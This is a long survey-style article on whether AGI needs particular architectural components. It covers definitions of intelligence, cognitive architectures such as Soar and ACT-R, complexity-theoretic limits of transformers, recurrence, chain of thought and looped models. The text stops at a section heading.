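# Architectural requirements for artificial general intelligence: memory, world models, agency and recurrence

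## What makes something an architectural requirement

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that can learn and perform about as wide a range of tasks as people can. Researchers disagree about the exact test for AGI, and more sharply about how to build it. Some expect today's language models to reach it through greater scale and further training, with roughly their current architecture. Others think these models lack necessary features, such as a state that carries forward in time, a memory that outlasts a session, a model that predicts the world, or goals pursued through action. A feature is an architectural requirement if no general intelligence could do without it.

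An architecture, in this sense, is the fixed organisation of a system: its components, how information flows between them, and which of them can change through learning. In *Symbolic architectures for cognition*, Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1989) took the term from computer hardware, where it means the structure that makes a machine programmable. They also pointed out that behaviour depends on the goal, the task and the system's knowledge as well as the architecture. A failure may therefore come from a missing component or only from missing knowledge, and it is often hard to tell which.

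### Networks, training and agents

A neural network is a large calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and in most systems they stay fixed during use. Activations are the temporary values the network computes from one particular input, and they disappear afterwards unless something stores them.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and passes it through a fixed stack of layers. In these layers, a mechanism called attention lets each position draw on all the positions before it in the input. The number of layers is the same for hard and easy questions. A recurrent network instead processes the sequence one item at a time, updating a running state at each step. Any information it keeps about earlier items has to fit in that state.

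Pretraining adjusts a language model's weights so that the model predicts the next token in an enormous body of text. In reinforcement learning, the system acts and receives a reward, and training makes rewarded actions more likely. Developers commonly apply reinforcement learning to language models after pretraining, for instance to make them reason at length before answering.

A language model by itself only turns input into output. To make an agent, developers put it in a scaffold, which is ordinary software that calls the model repeatedly, runs the tools it requests, saves notes and feeds the results back. Whether the system has lasting memory, for example, depends on whether "the system" includes the saved notes or only the network.

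### Two definitions of general intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected some 70 definitions of intelligence and condensed them, in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), into an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *Universal Intelligence* (2007) develops the same idea into a formal measure, which scores an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

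The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could in principle simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, and it has a fixed upper bound. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simpler environments count for more. Nobody can calculate a real agent's score this way, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) offers a workable substitute.

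In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet objects to measuring intelligence by skill, because a system with unlimited practice or unlimited built-in knowledge can become very skilled at any given task and still hardly generalise. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some scope of tasks, given its priors (the knowledge it starts with), its experience, and how difficult the generalisation is. He argues that general AI should be compared with humans and should start from similar priors.

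What counts as a requirement depends on which definition of intelligence is used. Legg and Hutter treat learning as implicit in theirs because an agent needs it to succeed in many environments, but their measure scores only success. For Chollet, intelligence consists of learning a lot from a little, and no amount of ready-made skill can replace that.

Many of the components that people propose for AGI are needed only when computation, storage or experience is scarce. Legg and Hutter regard resource limits as superfluous or wrong in a definition of intelligence, and the highest scorer on their measure is AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI keeps its whole history, weighs every computable explanation of that history, and plans accordingly. It doesn't need a selective memory or a compressed summary of its situation because it has unlimited storage and time, which is also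 why no computer could run it exactly.

In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) tries to combine the two definitions by calling a system generally intelligent if it can learn new skills and use them in any kind of task, given enough time and information. That last condition drops much of what Chollet required, since a very slow learner would qualify.

A third option is to include the components in the definition. In *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025) define "True Intelligence" by six components, including built-in drives and a central coordinating layer. They want human-like processes, which they distinguish from human-level results, and they admit that their definition is a stipulation. Because the six components are necessary only by definition, an engineer who just wants human-level results is given no reason to build them.

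### What a system must do and what it must contain

A functional requirement is something a system must be able to do, by whatever means, while a component requirement is a particular part or connection it must contain. Arguments about AGI often conflate the two.

Suppose an assistant must remember what happened last week. If a user mentions on Tuesday that a supplier has gone bankrupt, the assistant should not suggest ordering from that supplier the following Monday. One design trains on the conversation overnight, so that the fact ends up in the weights. Another has the scaffold write the fact to a file and look it up on Monday. A third keeps the whole week's conversation in a very long input and uses attention to find the sentence. All three can meet the requirement. The claim that AGI needs weights that change during use therefore needs a further argument, perhaps that a week's practice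 at a craft cannot be written down as notes, or that rereading a year of conversation takes too much compute. Either might be true, but both add a condition, about the kind of knowledge or the amount of compute, that was not part of the original requirement.

Newell and colleagues had reached much the same position from computer science. They argued that software can supply essentially any intellectual function, and that the architecture has to perform a function directly only under limiting conditions, such as those of speed or reliability. Because many different mechanisms had proved capable of the central functions, they described the architecture by what it does. Their ten requirements, drawn from what was known about humans, are therefore mostly functional. They include behaving flexibly, operating in real time, using vast amounts of knowledge, and learning continually from the environment.

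Even so, one item on Newell's list, the use of symbols and abstractions, was a mechanism. In *The Newell Test for a theory of cognition*, Anderson and Lebiere (2004) turned Newell's lists into twelve criteria for grading theories. They recast that item as the ability to combine diverse knowledge because, they argued, Newell had confused a mechanism with the function it serves.

Requirements also differ in strength. A part is necessary if no system without it could meet the definition, and a set of parts is sufficient if any system that has them would meet it. A part that is neither may still make a system cheaper, faster or easier to train, and often the evidence supports only this weaker claim. Under Bakshi's test for necessity, a requirement stays only if its absence would stop a system from meeting the definition across some non-trivial class of domains. This is the right test, but it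 is very hard to apply because it covers every system that lacks the part, including those that nobody has built.

### From Soar and ACT-R to the current proposals

Researchers have looked for the parts of a whole mind by building cognitive architectures, which are both theories of how minds work and runnable programs. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) describes the structure shared by the two best-known architectures. Working memory holds the current situation and goals, procedural memory holds knowledge of how to act (typically as if-then rules), and declarative memory holds facts and experiences. Perception and motor modules connect the system to the world. On each cycle, which takes about 50 milliseconds in models of people, procedural memory selects a single internal action based on the contents of working memory. That action may alter working memory, start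 a retrieval from declarative memory or trigger a movement. Learning adds to the memories but cannot change the modules or the connections between them.

ACT-R and Soar treat working memory differently. ACT-R restricts it to a fixed set of small buffers, so its models rely heavily on declarative memory to hold intermediate results. Soar sets no limit, and when its rules don't determine what to do next, it opens a "substate" in which it can reason about the impasse. Laird attributes such differences to purpose, since ACT-R's developers mainly wanted to model human behaviour and Soar's mainly wanted to build capable agents. A tight limit on working memory helps with modelling human behaviour but hinders agents in the real world, so developers work around it by adding buffers for particular tasks.

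In 2017 Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom distilled the common features of ACT-R, Soar and a third architecture, Sigma, into what is now called the Common Model of Cognition. It has the five modules just described but none for planning, language or reasoning about one's own thoughts, which are supposed to arise from long sequences of ordinary cycles. According to the page for USC's *2017 Symposium* on the model, an omission often marks a point where the field still needs a consensus, so it does not always mean that something is unimportant.

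Laird describes architectures of this kind as designed to be *sufficient* for cognitive models and AI agents. *Bridging Generative Networks with the Common Model of Cognition* (2024) describes the same five modules as *necessary* for human-like intelligence. Convergence among designers who all made similar choices is weak evidence about designs that nobody tried. In *Two Problems Afflicting the Search for a Standard Model of the Mind*, Bello and Bringsjord question whether the standard of evidence for convergence was good enough. The architectures were also not independent, since Rosenbloom worked on both Soar and Sigma.

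Since 2022 the question has shifted to systems that learn most of what they know. Yann LeCun has proposed a design built from trainable modules, and Richard Sutton has proposed OaK, which learns from experience throughout its lifetime. CoALA, a blueprint for language agents, takes modular memory and a decision cycle from the older cognitive architectures. Others have published lists of requirements. Subasioglu and Subasioglu complain that the people now driving AGI development no longer consult the cognitive architectures, but their own list also departs from that tradition. Their coordinating layer seems to be the kind of extra module that is unnecessary under the Common Model, and they accept that they need to explain why ordinary cycles could not do its work.

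### Five kinds of evidence

Only a mathematical proof can fully establish necessity. Such a proof typically shows that any agent, including one nobody has thought of yet, must carry a certain kind of information if it performs well enough on some class of tasks. The premises are the weak points, since the class of tasks may be unrealistic or the standard of performance too high. The conclusion is usually about information, which could be stored in a separate module or spread across the weights, so the proof supports a functional requirement but not a requirement for a particular component.

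Results about what a network can compute show that a network of a given type, such as one with a fixed number of layers, cannot solve a given problem for inputs of every length. They are useful for ruling out designs, but many rest on unproved conjectures about which problems are harder than others, and they often have little bearing on inputs of ordinary size. They also tend to concern a single pass through the network. A model that can write down intermediate steps and read them back, or call a program, may still be able to solve the problem.

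The best evidence that a component is useful comes from training two networks on the same data with the same computing budget and changing only that component. The result holds for the sizes and tasks tested, but the losing design may catch up with more scale or better tuning. Disabling part of a trained network gives similarly limited evidence. Subasioglu and Subasioglu first required a distinct module, but research on the insides of trained networks finds functions spread across many neurons. They now count a component as present if removing or steering the features behind it changes the behaviour it should produce. This test shows what one network relies on, though a different network might manage without it.

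Brains and children prove that general intelligence is possible, and that some combination of parts is enough for it. Subasioglu and Subasioglu use the brain in roughly this way, as evidence about which arrangements suffice. But brains can't show which parts are essential and which are accidental because, as Bakshi stresses, humans are a sample of one. *Towards a Predictive Processing Implementation of the Common Model of Cognition* (2021) cites scans of 200 people across seven tasks whose patterns of activity fit the Common Model's modules and connections. This is decent support for the model as an account of people, but it has no bearing on whether a machine needs the same modules. A newborn seems to lack the abilities it would need to acquire the rest, which Newell and colleagues took as a hint of some specialised built-in structure, though they could not say what.

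The failures of present systems are the most persuasive evidence in conversation, but probably the weakest logically. A failure shows that one system, with its particular training and scaffold, did not do something. Subasioglu and Subasioglu concede that one such argument no longer holds. People could once argue that language models deliberate only when a prompt makes them, but reinforcement learning has since produced models that do so unprompted, which took a change in training rather than a new component. They also describe the history of ARC, a set of abstract puzzles that Chollet introduced to measure reasoning about novel problems. Until early 2024 the best scores stayed around 34%, well below human scores, even as language models grew much larger. Some later systems passed the human scores, often through heavy search and adaptation during the test, and Subasioglu and Subasioglu attribute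 this more to computing power than to advances in architecture. The early scores fairly described the models of the time, but they could not show whether improvement would come from a new component, different training or more computation when answering.

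## Deciding whether a model needs recurrence

The case for recurrence starts from state tracking, which means updating a compact summary of a changing situation as each new input arrives. Someone who follows a chess game by ear does this. After each move the listener has a new picture of the board, and needs only that picture and the next move to form the one after. In symbols,

s_t = f(s_(t−1), x_t)

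where x_t is the input at step t, s_t is the state after that input, and f is the update rule. A recurrent network carries out this formula literally. A transformer instead keeps the whole list of moves and works out what it needs by looking back over them.

Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, argue that looking back becomes unreliable when the state changes many times, and that the remedy is to build recurrence into the network. (Some neuroscientists hold that recurrent processing in the brain produces conscious experience, which is a different claim and gets no support from anything here.)

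### The argument from depth

A transformer is a feedforward network, so within one pass, information moves only upwards through the layers. Attention lets a layer use information about earlier words, but only what lower layers have computed.

Suppose the network computes the state at its fifth layer. The next state depends on that one and a new input, so it can't appear before layer six, and the state after that can't appear before layer seven. Each update takes at least one layer, so a network with 60 layers can make at most 60 such updates, while a long debugging session may involve hundreds.

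Because information only moves up through the layers, the network is also limited before it runs out of layers. If it reaches a conclusion about one word at layer 40, layers 1 to 40 cannot use that conclusion when they process later words.

Mozer and colleagues illustrate this with a story about Fred, who takes the day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. In 2025, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether Fred should wear boots or sandals, and it gave advice suited to a river bank. When they then asked whether he was likely to find an ATM at this bank, it answered that this was highly likely, because most banks near popular fishing waters have one. To explain the error, they point to experiments by Lepori and colleagues on a smaller model, Gemma2-9B. Its shallow layers represented "bank" as a mixture of both meanings, and only deeper layers resolved it to the river meaning. At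 the ATM question, the early layers still had only the usual association between banks and money.

Gemini sometimes answered correctly. Mozer and colleagues say that newer and more powerful models make this error much less often, but still regard it as a sign of a fundamental limitation. They may be right, but if models with the same upward flow can mostly avoid the error, its frequency depends a good deal on size and training.

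Another example is a guessing game. Gemini 3, in its fast mode, had to think of a number between 1 and 100 and answer each guess with "higher" or "lower". It answered "lower" to 60, "lower" to 41 and then "higher" to 70, which no number can satisfy. The model had no private working memory to keep a number in, but it could have stayed consistent by checking its earlier answers.

The guessing game is weaker evidence for the depth argument than the bank story. To stay consistent, the model has to find the lowest guess it answered with "lower" and the highest it answered with "higher". A few layers of attention should be enough for that, however long the game is. In thinking mode, the model chose 42 and wrote it down, then answered "lower" when the user guessed 42. The number was part of the input that time, so a shortage of layers can't explain the mistake.

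### When a network can take a shortcut

A model can often compute the current state without passing through every earlier one, although the depth argument assumes it can't. Mozer and colleagues give the example of parity, which is whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd or even number of 1s. A recurrent network can keep a single bit and flip it whenever a 1 arrives, which takes 1,024 steps for 1,024 bits. A transformer can combine neighbouring bits in pairs. For the string 10110100, the first layer finds the parity of each pair, which gives 1, 0, 1, 0. The second layer combines those in pairs to get 1, 1, and the third gets 0, so the number of 1s is even. Each layer halves the number of values, so a string of n bits needs log2 n layers. For 1,024 bits that is 10 layers, and doubling the length adds one more.

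The shortcut works because the network can summarise how a stretch of input changes the state without knowing what the state was beforehand. Any stretch of bits either flips the running parity or leaves it unchanged, and one bit records which. Two of these summaries combine into another of the same size, so the network can work on all parts of the string at once.

In principle, every update rule allows such summaries, because a summary can list the ending state that a stretch of input produces from each possible starting state. If the state can take only five values, this list is a table with five entries, and combining summaries in pairs works well. If the state is a computer memory of 100 bits, the table needs 2^100 entries, more than any machine could store. A practical shortcut then exists only if the rule has a special structure that keeps the summaries short. Parity and running totals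 have such a structure, but none is generally known for programs in which each result determines which instruction runs next.

Transformers often don't have to combine pieces of information. In the 1990s, researchers tested recurrent networks on the "latch" problem, which requires keeping one early piece of information across a long gap. This was hard for recurrent networks of the time, but a transformer can look the information up. The state may also be divisible into parts. A model following two people around a house can track each person separately and needs an update only when one of them moves. Mozer and colleagues credit much of the transformer's success to retrieval and to this splitting of the state. They also cite work that found pairwise schemes inside trained models.

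### What the proofs assume

These limits can be stated exactly using complexity theory, which describes a computation as a circuit of simple logic gates. The circuit's depth is the length of the longest chain of gates between input and output, so it measures how many steps have to come one after another. The number of gates may grow only as a power of the input length n, since a shallow circuit of exponential size could store every answer.

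| Class | What it allows | A problem in the class |
|---|---|---|
| TC0 | Depth that stays fixed as the input grows, with gates that can take a majority vote over many inputs | Parity |
| NC1 | Depth that grows with log n, with gates that take two inputs | Tracking the order of five objects through a long series of swaps |
| NL | Memory that grows with log n, plus the ability to guess | Deciding whether a directed graph has a route from one point to another |
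| TC | Depth that grows as a power of log n, with majority gates | Pairing everyone in two groups with a willing partner |
| P | Running time that grows as a power of n | Predicting a distant row of the cellular automaton Rule 110 |

Each class contains all those above it. Most researchers believe each is also strictly larger than the one above, but nobody has proved this for any step in the table.

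Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2023 that a single pass through a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision stays within TC0. Parity is no obstacle in theory, because a shallow circuit can count all the 1s at once and check whether the total is odd. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) notes that early proofs did rule out parity for simplified transformers whose attention picks out a single position. Tracking the five objects is a better test because, if NC1 is larger than TC0, every fixed transformer fails at some length of swap sequence.

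The input length at which a fixed-depth transformer fails may be very large. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer can track a state with a fixed number of values, and find routes in a graph, if its number of layers grows with log n, where n is the input length. For the graph problem, some transformer with d layers works on every graph of up to 2^((d−20)/2) points, which is 1,024 points for 40 layers and about a billion for 80. Their construction combines ordinary attention with attention that also covers later parts of the input, which language models normally lack.

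A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training will find them. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) cites one study in which leading language models were almost perfect on small graphs, and another in which transformers had more trouble learning the task as the graphs grew. In practice, a transformer may therefore fail well before it reaches its theoretical limit, because training didn't find suitable weights.

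Many of the proofs that more layers are *necessary* depend on conjectures. *Let Me Think!* (2025) relies on the common belief that TC0 circuits can't decide whether two points in a graph are connected. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) uses a conjecture about how many rounds of communication a cluster of computers needs for the same problem. Mozer and colleagues cite a proof by Fagnou and colleagues that a transformer needs log n + 1 layers to follow an entity through n changes of state, and they state this result without any such condition.

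*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) is about harder problems. Liu and colleagues call a problem inherently serial if it lies outside TC, so that even a depth growing as a power of log n would not be enough to solve it. Such problems exist only if TC is smaller than P, which they state as an assumption. One of their examples is Rule 110, a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Eight rules cover all the cases, yet the pattern can carry out any computation. Predicting a distant row is also P-complete, meaning that a fast parallel method for it would yield one for every problem in P. Liu and colleagues propose that the motion of many colliding bodies, sequential decision-making and mathematical question answering are inherently serial too, and that more parallel hardware can't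 replace more steps on any of them.

By this definition, tracking the five objects is not inherently serial, because doubling the number of swaps adds only a constant number of layers. Predicting Rule 110, however, seems to take a number of steps proportional to the number of rows. Anyone who claims that a task needs recurrence should say which of these it resembles. Liu and colleagues also concede that their definition describes the worst case. Most instances in practice might have a parallel solution, or an approximation might be good enough.

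They also use video to show that carrying a good state forward saves a model from redoing a long calculation. When a ball rolls behind a box, a model that has kept the ball's position and speed can work out the next moment with little computation. If it has lost them, it has to replay the motion step by step from the last frame in which the ball was visible, which makes the problem serial.

### Why a running state isn't enough

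State-space models seem to offer a running state without the slow training of older recurrent networks. Their update is linear:

s_t = A_t s_(t−1) + b_t

where the matrix A_t and the vector b_t may depend on the current input. *PICASO* (2025) unrolls this kind of formula over many steps, and all that is left is products of matrices and a sum. The product of two matrices is another matrix of the same size, which is just the sort of compact summary that made parity easy. A computer can therefore process the whole sequence in parallel during training.

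The usual versions restrict the matrix further. Some use the same matrix at every step. Others, such as Mamba, let it vary with the input but keep it diagonal, so the update only multiplies each component of the state by its own number. The order of these multiplications doesn't matter, and a shallow circuit can do them all together. These models therefore stay in TC0 and, as Mozer and colleagues point out, are no more expressive than an ordinary transformer, even though they carry a state forward in time.

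*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) shows that a linear model can track permutations if its transition matrix is free to vary with the input, so the restriction on the matrix matters more here than linearity. A matrix can represent a swap of two objects, and multiplying such matrices in order gives the current arrangement. The modified model learned the task with a single layer and could still be trained in parallel. It remained unclear whether such a design would work for large language models.

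Keiblinger (2025) sets a much stricter standard in *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models*. A model is "recurrence-complete" if it can represent any rule that computes the next state from earlier states and the current input. Keiblinger claims that a model can't be recurrence-complete if its training or use can run in parallel over the sequence. The argument, by contradiction, comes from Zhang and colleagues. If a model can compute the state at step t+1 at the same time as the state at step t, then the later state doesn't depend on the earlier one, so the model isn't recurrent.

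This shows that a parallel model doesn't pass through the states one by one, but not that it ends up with a different answer. Parity, for example, fits the definition of a recurrent update, and a parallel method still computes it correctly. Ruling out *every* parallel method for some polynomial-time rule would require a result such as TC ≠ P, and nobody has proved one.

Keiblinger's experiments are more informative. One task gives the model a short computer program in which instructions can jump forward but never back, so the model has to work through the earlier instructions to determine whether a later one runs. Transformers and Mamba failed as the chain of dependent steps got longer. A single-layer LSTM, a recurrent network from the 1990s, kept working on substantially longer chains. Keiblinger predicts that a parallel model fails once the number of dependent steps exceeds some multiple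 of its number of layers, and the results fit that prediction. Keiblinger also expects this limit to affect software agents, whose commands change files in ways that the screen doesn't show. The experiments are weaker evidence about an agent that can stop and write down its progress.

### The complexity results of 2026

Most of these limits depend on unproved separations between complexity classes. AI systems settled many open problems in complexity theory during the autumn of 2026, but none of the results discussed below proves or refutes these separations.

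The result that looks closest is VP ≠ VNP, which Anthropic and OpenAI each proved in November. It concerns the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute certain polynomials. Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that it doesn't imply the corresponding statement about ordinary logic circuits and gives no technique for separating the traditional complexity classes. Even that statement would address whether shallow circuits can count the solutions of hard search problems, not whether they can solve every problem in P.

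The other results don't bear on how many steps must happen in sequence. OpenAI's proof that L = BPL, which Aaronson (2026) lists in *The Mathocalypse*, shows that random choices add no power to a computation with very little memory. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis concerned the running time of a logic problem that many researchers had expected to need exponential time. A proof of P ≠ NP wouldn't settle that question, because every problem in P could still be parallelizable.

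But the refutation does weaken the argument that most researchers believe it. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) says he lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% because of it, then raised it to 96% after VP ≠ VNP. A result closer to parallel computing came in June 2026, when five researchers gave a fast parallel method for pairing everyone in two groups with a willing partner. This settled a question from the 1980s, as Aaronson (2026) recounts in *Bipartite matching is in NC!* (NC is another name for the class TC.) Nobody had shown that problem to be P-complete, so TC ≠ P is as plausible as before. Still, the result shows that a fast parallel method can exist even when people have failed for decades to find one.

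### Chain of thought as a substitute

The limits described so far apply to a single pass through the network. A language model that writes a chain of thought makes many passes, and each token it writes becomes part of the input to the next one. A conclusion from the top layer can therefore return to the bottom, where every layer can use it. A model with 60 layers that writes 1,000 tokens goes through up to 60,000 layers in sequence. To compute parity, it can write the running result after each bit, so each step needs only the last result and the next bit.

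Chain of thought changes what a transformer can compute. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2024 that if the length of the chain may grow as a power of the input length, a transformer can solve every problem in P. That includes Rule 110 and all the other inherently serial problems in P, so Liu and colleagues list chain of thought, along with recurrent networks, among the methods that can solve them. The steps help because they run in sequence, and *Let Me Think!* argues that one long chain can do as much as exponentially many short ones.

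A stronger standard is Turing completeness, the ability to run any program given unlimited memory and time. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, observe that much of the earlier work builds a different transformer for each maximum input length. They prove that a single fixed transformer with finite-precision numbers, given inputs of any length, isn't Turing complete even with chain of thought and can't do arithmetic on expressions of unlimited length. Rounding eventually makes the codes for different positions repeat and turns very small attention weights into zero. Other papers they cite find that fixed-size transformers are Turing complete under different assumptions.

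Another result assumes infinite precision. In a network with L layers and an input of n tokens, changing any one token except the last can alter the result of a pass by at most a constant times (ln n)^(L−1)/n. On a long enough input, a single token therefore hardly affects the result, and the model can't answer with any fixed degree of confidence when the answer depends on that token. But for 60 layers, ignoring the constant, the bound falls below 1 only at about 10^150 tokens, so it has no bearing on the inputs that real models receive.

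Qiao and colleagues then put transformers inside an agent. One transformer chooses what to do, another carries it out, a memory module stores the results, and the agent can call simple tools. They prove that for any Turing machine, some agent of this design computes the same thing. The memory can keep growing, while each transformer has finite precision and a fixed size. The theorem shows that a suitable agent exists for each program, not that today's language models would run a long program without errors. But it does refute the idea that building a system from feedforward transformers puts an absolute limit on what it can compute.

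Such an agent is recurrent when seen from outside. The contents of its memory are the state, and each round of calls computes a new state from the old one and the latest input. The loop is in ordinary software instead of in the network's connections.

### Possible but wasteful

Mozer and colleagues accept that chain of thought adds computing power, and they think this is why leading models have come to depend on it. But they object that every written step takes computation and fills up the context window, including steps that people take without noticing. It makes sense to talk yourself through a calculus problem, but a reader doesn't have to keep repeating how two characters in a novel are related. They call written reasoning a "cop out" for such everyday inferences.

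*Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* proves that models combining attention with a recurrent component can solve certain problems with shorter scratchpads than transformers need. The comparison isn't exact, because the lower bound on scratchpad length is for transformers with standard attention, while the upper bound is for hybrids with a restricted variant of it.

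Recurrence can slow training, as Mozer and colleagues acknowledge. If a network can apply an arbitrary update rule for any number of steps, it has to process the training text sequentially, which is slow on hardware built for parallel work. They suggest training an ordinary transformer first and adding recurrence only at a later stage. Written reasoning partly avoids the problem. When the training text already contains the intermediate steps, the model can learn from all of them at once and take them in sequence only when it is used. Mozer and colleagues remark that even sceptics should expect a model with implicit state to be more powerful. This holds if recurrence doesn't make training less efficient, but with a fixed amount of training compute, the recurrent model might have to be smaller or train on less data.

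Keiblinger raises a different concern about written reasoning, that a model must take in its observations correctly before it can reason about them. If an agent reads 10,000 lines of a log in one pass before writing anything, its first sentence may already describe the wrong state. The agent could solve this in principle by going back through the log and writing down the state after each entry, but that would be an extreme case of the waste that Mozer and colleagues criticize.

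Only the claim about serial computation holds up. If TC is smaller than P, some tasks require a system to take more and more dependent steps as the input grows, and a general intelligence will presumably meet some of them. Recurrent connections inside the network can meet this functional requirement, but so can chain of thought or an agent's loop, so recurrence is not a necessary component. It may still be more efficient for some jobs. A coding agent can stop to write notes at any point, but a robot catching a falling cup has no time to write out its reasoning between camera frames, so a state inside the network is much more likely to justify the resources needed to train it.

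## Choosing a kind of recurrence: results from trained models

A designer adding recurrence inside a network must decide what to feed back, where to send it and how often. Mozer and colleagues sort existing designs by two properties. The first is the direction of the recurrence, which can run over depth (from a deep layer back to a shallower one), over steps (from one input token to the next), or both. The second is how many tokens the model reads per recurrent step. Some models read a whole passage between updates, some update once per token, and some update several times before reading the next token.

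| Kind | What goes back, and where | Can training run in parallel over the text? | Can it carry a state indefinitely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looped layers | The output of a block of layers returns to the start of that block | Yes | No |
| Linear state, as in Mamba and DeltaNet | A layer's state passes to the same layer at the next token | Yes | Only for some update rules |
| Deep-to-shallow feedback | A deep layer's state enters a shallow layer at the next token | Only approximately | Yes |
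| Continuous thoughts | The top layer's state becomes the next input, several times before the next token | No | In some designs |
| Block recurrence | A summary of one stretch of text passes to the next stretch | Within a stretch | Yes, with one update per stretch |

Mozer and colleagues define a recurrent step as a dependency that rules out parallel training. Applied strictly, this definition would exclude Mamba and DeltaNet, but they list both anyway.

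### Looping the same layers

A looped transformer runs one block of layers several times before it predicts the next token, which adds computation without adding weights. It still has the depth limit. Running four layers 32 times is the same as running a 128-layer stack with shared weights, and a long enough input still needs more sequential steps than that stack can perform. Adding loops raises the limit but increases the computation for every token.

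*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known example, Huginn, a language model with 3.5 billion parameters trained on 800 billion tokens. Two layers convert the input into an internal representation, a core of four layers runs repeatedly, and two final layers make the prediction. The core starts from a random state and receives the input again on every loop, which helps it settle on a result that doesn't depend on that state. During training, the number of loops varied randomly around a mean of 32. To save memory, only the last eight loops contributed to the core's learning signal.

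With 32 loops, Huginn's eight layers have an effective depth of 132. Extra loops at test time improved its reasoning scores, though the gains levelled off after fewer loops on easy science questions than on grade-school maths problems. Geiping and colleagues only had the computing time for one large run, so their result does not show whether a larger model without loops would have scored higher with the same compute.

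Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Loop the Loopies!* that that comparison matters most, because looping a model N times multiplies its training compute by about N. They would compare Huginn with an ordinary model of 112 billion parameters, which is 32 times Huginn's 3.5 billion. This seems too harsh, since only about 1.5 billion of Huginn's parameters are looped. Geiping and colleagues put the equivalent at 50 billion, still far more than 3.5 billion.

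In the most careful analysis, *Truncate or Not?* (2026), Xiong, Chen and colleagues trained nearly 600 models with 58 to 919 million parameters and fitted a formula to the results. The formula predicts that not looping works best if the designer can freely choose the model's size. Two loops do almost as well. A looped model with 344 million parameters reached a prediction loss of 2.36, against 2.37 for an ordinary model with 471 million (lower is better). The looped model had 27% fewer parameters but used 8% more compute, so looping mainly saves memory.

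Gao and colleagues got a more favourable result at a larger scale. Their model, Loopie, has 20 billion parameters, about 2 billion of them active per token, and runs each layer twice before moving to the next. After about 600 billion training tokens, it overtook a 30-billion-parameter model without loops. However, they matched the two models on training time, and they estimate that Loopie does about 1.4 times as much arithmetic per token. It makes up for this by storing fewer layers, which frees memory for larger batches. The result is still a gain for someone who pays for hardware by the hour, but it depends on how the hardware is used as well as on the loop.

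Looping also makes a model slower to use. Each loop adds a full pass through the block, and standard software stores separate attention data for every loop, as *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out. *Allocating Recurrent Compute in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that a model can keep the benefit of looping while repeating only the part of each layer that mixes information between tokens.

### Reasoning in continuous thoughts

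A model that writes a chain of thought has to compress its top-layer state into a single token before each new pass. COCONUT, short for "chain of continuous thought", skips that compression by using the state directly as the next input. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) applied this method to GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They first trained it on written reasoning, then replaced the written steps with continuous thoughts, one step at a time.

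In ProsQA, the main test used by Hao and colleagues, the model must work out which conclusion follows from a network of logical relations. With ordinary chain of thought, the model often invented relations or followed a path to the wrong target. COCONUT was more accurate and generated fewer tokens, and its accuracy rose as more of the reasoning moved into continuous thoughts. Hao and colleagues think a continuous thought can hold several possible next steps at once, whereas a written step commits the model to one. Continuous thoughts also helped with grade-school maths, but Hao and colleagues claim an advantage over written reasoning only on the logic tasks.

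Training is hard to parallelize because each continuous thought depends on the one before. A training example with six continuous thoughts needs seven forward passes in sequence, whereas a model can learn from written steps in parallel.

### Which part solved the puzzles

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), released in 2025, has 27 million parameters divided between a slow module meant for planning and a fast module meant for detail, an arrangement inspired by the brain. Its developers reported a score of about 40% on ARC-AGI-1, the original version of Chollet's puzzles, at a time when some far larger language models scored lower. The result seemed to show the value of the two-module structure.

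ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC competition, tested HRM in August 2025 and measured 32% on a set of hidden puzzles. It then ran ablations, removing or replacing one part at a time to see how the score changed. When an ordinary transformer of similar size replaced the two modules, it scored within about five percentage points of HRM without any tuning. The outer loop, in which the model repeatedly revises its answer, made a much bigger difference. The first revision alone added 13 points.

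Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) then replaced the hierarchy's two modules with a single network of about 7 million parameters and kept the repeated refinement. TRM scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. In *S-AI-Recursive*, Slaoui (2026) objects that TRM stops when a fixed budget runs out, whether or not its answer has settled, and that it starts every problem from scratch.

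HRM's score was evidence for the whole package, including the outer loop and the training method. The ablations showed that the hierarchy in its name, the split into slow and fast modules, contributed little. Without them, readers could easily have concluded that abstract reasoning needs this split. Loopie's score is hard to interpret for the same reason. Its final version scores 92% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, but only after 2 trillion tokens of supervised training and then reinforcement learning, so the result provides very little evidence about the value of running each layer twice.

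The ARC results also have little bearing on state tracking. The whole puzzle is available from the start, so the network refines an answer to a fixed question and doesn't have to follow a changing situation.

### Carrying a state from token to token

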